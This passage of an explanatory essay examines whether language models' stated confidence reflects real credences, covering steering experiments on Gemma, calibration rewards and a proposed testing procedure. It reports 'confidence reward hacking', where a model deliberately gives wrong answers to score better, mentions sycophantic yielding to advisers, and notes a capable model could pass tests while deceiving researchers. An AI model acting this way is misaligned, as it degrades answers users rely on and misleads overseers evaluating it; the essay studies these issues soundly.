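This also helps fix the scale of the number behind a model's answers. A model that wrote "95%" wherever it bet as though its credence were 0.7 would not act at the thresholds it was told to use. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the thresholds it was given, so its reports and decisions seem to share a scale, at least in the range tested. Those thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, all much lower than the 91% or more that Wang and colleagues' larger penalties required.

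### Changing an answer after advice

We can also compare a model's confidence with how it responds to disagreement. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in one of two answers and then hears from an adviser who is right three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, its credence should rise to 0.82 if the adviser agrees and fall to 0.33 if the adviser disagrees.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found two departures from this pattern in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it. The researchers could separate these effects because they could measure a model's confidence when it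 had no memory of its first answer, which they could not do with a person.

This doesn't show that the models lack credences. The students in *Managing Self-Confidence* also weighed favourable and unfavourable messages unequally, though in the opposite direction from the models. But a model might also give in to an adviser from a habit of agreeing with people, without becoming less confident. When a model changes its answer, we would therefore want to know whether it would bet on the new one.

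### Altering the state behind a report

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that in many cases probes did better than a model's outputs only because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is lying, although some researchers had interpreted it that way.

We learn more from changing the activations. In a technique called steering, researchers average a model's activations separately over answers it rated highly and answers it rated poorly. They then add or subtract the difference between these averages in the model's activations while it works on a new question.

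Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Adding a steering vector for high confidence at the line break just after the answer raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Steering just before the rating also worked, but in later layers. This suggests that the model assesses the answer as it finishes reading it, and later retrieves that assessment to write the rating.

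In another experiment, the researchers took the activations at that line break from a question on which the model had reported low confidence and inserted them while it was rating an answer it was confident about. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised its confidence. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the disturbance from inserting foreign activations can't alone explain the change. The activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain.

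These are good reasons to think that Gemma's reports depend on an internal assessment of its answers. But the experiments measured only its reports, and we would also want the assessment to guide Gemma's choices before calling it a credence.

The steering experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured how often Gemma 3 27B chose to abstain. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Steering along a single direction in the activations therefore had a large effect on whether the model answered.

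It is less clear that this direction represents confidence. The researchers found it by comparing questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it favoured one only slightly. The difference might partly reflect a readiness to answer, whatever the chance of being right. The researchers calculated that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, but their measure of confidence included the probability of the token for abstaining. The model normally abstains when that token is the most probable, so the measure is very close to the choice it was supposed to explain.

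The two experiments together don't show that one state controls both reports and choices. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that steering just before Gemma gave its answer had no effect on the confidence it stated afterwards, whereas steering at the equivalent point in the abstention experiment changed its choices a great deal. The tasks and steering directions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but reports and choices might depend on different states.

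### Confidence, or readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, comes closer to connecting stated confidence with choices. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they rated their confidence.

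The models' confidence ratings predicted whether they would later give or withhold an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The comparison used pairs of answers. For the decision, it measured how often an answer that a model gave had a higher rating than one it withheld. For correctness, it measured how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. Either figure would be 50% if the ratings were unrelated to what was being predicted. On average, the figure for the decision was 16 percentage points higher than the figure for correctness. This was true of both models that reason step by step and models that don't.

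We should expect some gap of this kind even if the ratings are simply credences. If Ines bets on rain exactly when her credence is above 0.7, her credence predicts her bets perfectly, but it can't predict the weather perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever they shared with the probabilities of the answer tokens. In the models that don't reason step by step, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. What was left of the ratings still predicted these models' decisions, putting 64% of pairs in the expected order in the typical case. It didn't predict correctness, where the figure was 49%, about what chance would give. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly expresses how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

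But an inaccurate credence would produce the same result. Suppose Ines relies on the forecast and on a barometer that, unknown to her, is broken. The barometer's readings are unrelated to the weather, but they affect her credence in rain, and so her reports and bets. If we removed the forecast's influence from her reports, what remained would predict her bets but not the rain, and it would still be part of her credence. Kumaran grants that a model's confidence needn't be accurate to count as confidence.

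The activations fit either reading. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before the model had been asked to make the later decision, predicted that decision, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. A probe that predicted whether the answer was right ordered 66% correctly. When Kumaran steered the activations towards low confidence, along the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't share, the model withheld more answers. So something connected with the reports affects choices, although the paper describes the effect of steering on the decisions and not on the reports.

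We could separate a credence from mere readiness by letting the model bet against its own answer. A more confident model should be more willing to bet that "Keller" is right and less willing to bet that it is wrong, while a model that is merely bolder would be more willing to take both bets. This is how Ines's friend could distinguish Felix's dislike of losses from a low credence.

Anthropic's work on introspection mostly concerns states other than confidence, but it is relevant to whether models can report their confidence accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into models and told them that this might happen. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept, but it also added descriptions that may have had no basis in its activations. So a report can depend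 on an internal state and still be partly invented. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report finding a set of representations in a model's middle layers that the model can put into words. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. If confidence is one of these representations, researchers could alter it and see whether the model's bets change along with its reports.

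### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can also change what models report by training them. According to Wang and colleagues, Tian and others found in 2023 that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences. This may be because training worsened the calibration of the token probabilities, which Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest can happen, rather than because it improved the reports.

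Another common kind of training rewards a model only for right answers. A wrong guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that this makes calibration worse, and proposes adding the quadratic scoring rule to the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the model then loses the square of the difference between that number and its stated confidence *q*. If its chance of being right is *p*, then

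expected reward = *p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The first term rewards answers that are more likely to be right, and the second rewards accurate confidence. If *p* is 0.7, a model that writes "70%" gets an average reward of 0.49, while one that writes "95%" gets about 0.43. In experiments, this reward improved calibration and kept the answers accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward that depends on the confidence a model expresses both while reasoning and in its final answer.

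If the reward gives too little weight to correctness, a model can do better by deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose a right answer earned only 0.2 points. A model whose answer had a 0.7 chance of being right would do best to write "70%" beside it, earning 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.07 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and writing "0%", so a model's calibration can improve because its answers have got worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen in practice.

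Even when the training works as intended, it rewards reports that match results, whether or not they match the model's credences. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that, under its version of the quadratic rule, the best possible model would always write the number closest to its true chance of being right. Such a model could learn that its answers about small-town bridges are right 60% of the time and report 60%, without that number affecting what it does next.

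Suppose a model wrote "95%" for answers like "Keller" before training and writes "60%" after it. We could offer the model bets before and after training to find out whether its choices match its stated confidence.

| Bets before training | Bets after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As if its credence were 0.6 | As if its credence were 0.6 | The report now matches a state that already guided its choices |
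| As if its credence were 0.95 | As if its credence were 0.6 | Training changed the state behind both, or changed two separate habits |
| As if its credence were 0.95 | As if its credence were 0.95 | Training changed only the report |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also shows that weighting a model's answers by its stated confidence can improve the final result. The stated confidence is therefore useful, but the weighting isn't a bet by the model, so we can't use it to determine which row of the table is right.

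### How to test a new claim

Suppose a developer claims that a new model's stated confidence is its credence. We could test the claim in four steps.

1. *Ask for the report and offer the choice in separate conversations.* Otherwise the model could pick a bet that fits the number it has just written. We should repeat both many times, and either show the model its answer in both conversations or in neither, because seeing its own answer can raise its confidence. Separate conversations can also lead a model to different views, so some pairs should continue from the same piece of reasoning, with no number in it, as in one of Smolin and Wilder's experiments. It would count against the claim if the report and the choice matched only when the model could see its earlier number.

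2. *Vary the wording and the stakes.* If a model writes "80%", wants points and isn't averse to risk, it should answer when the penalty is below 4 points and decline when it is above 4. Its report should stay at about 80% throughout. It would count against the claim if the report changed with the penalty, if the choices didn't, or if describing the same decision as a bet changed the result. A model that always declines a little early may just be cautious. To check that it responds to points at all, we can first offer it bets on a bag with a known number of red balls. If it handles those well but ignores the penalty when its own answers are at stake, the failure is more serious. We should also report the results for every wording we try, not just the one that works best.

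3. *Alter the internal state that is supposed to be the credence.* If we steer it upwards, the model should report more confidence, accept worse odds on its answer being right and demand better odds to bet that it is wrong. It would count against the claim if only the report changed, if only the choices changed, or if the model became keener to take both bets. We also need to check that equally large random changes don't have the same effect, and that the steering hasn't simply changed which answer the model prefers.

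4. *Try new tasks without adjusting anything.* If we found the state using trivia questions, steering it should have similar effects on reports and bets about patients or elections. The rule that connects the model's reports to its bets should carry over too. It would count against the claim if every new task needed its own rule or its own steering direction.

A model that passed the first two steps could still be misreporting consistently. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that a capable enough model could pass the paper's tests while deceiving the researchers. The third step makes such deception harder, but it requires access to the model's activations, so for many commercial models only the developer can carry it out.

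### The strongest evidence on each side

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence for reading stated confidence as a credence. In the most capable models they tested, one written probability predicted many different decisions nearly as well as all the model's other answers combined. A number inferred from several answers also predicted decisions in an area their method had not been fitted to. A habit of writing "95%" after every answer couldn't produce these results. Smolin and Wilder did not alter any activations, but the experiments on Gemma make it more plausible that such reports come from an internal assessment.

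Wang and colleagues found that models keep answering even when a wrong answer loses 100 times as many points as a right answer gains. This is the best evidence that models' stated confidence doesn't match their choices. If a person said she was 67% sure and kept answering on those terms, we would doubt either that she was 67% sure or that she cared about the points.

The two results can both be right. Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments, where a model has no particular habit of saying yes. Wang and colleagues asked models whether to answer a question, and developers train models to answer. A strong habit of answering could override a model's credence, just as Oscar's disgust drives him from the room although he thinks the cockroach is harmless. The studies also used different models, and Smolin and Wilder's best results came from newer ones.

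Smolin and Wilder's result bears more on whether there is a credence behind the report, because it covers many decisions, while Wang and colleagues' covers only one kind. But Wang and colleagues' result means we can't assume a model will act on the confidence it states. The obvious next experiment is to give GPT-5.6 Terra the high penalties and let it bet on its answers as well as withhold them.

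None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The experiments that changed choices by steering used only Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, while the closest matches between reports and choices came from GPT-5.6 Terra and other commercial models, whose internal states the researchers could not examine.
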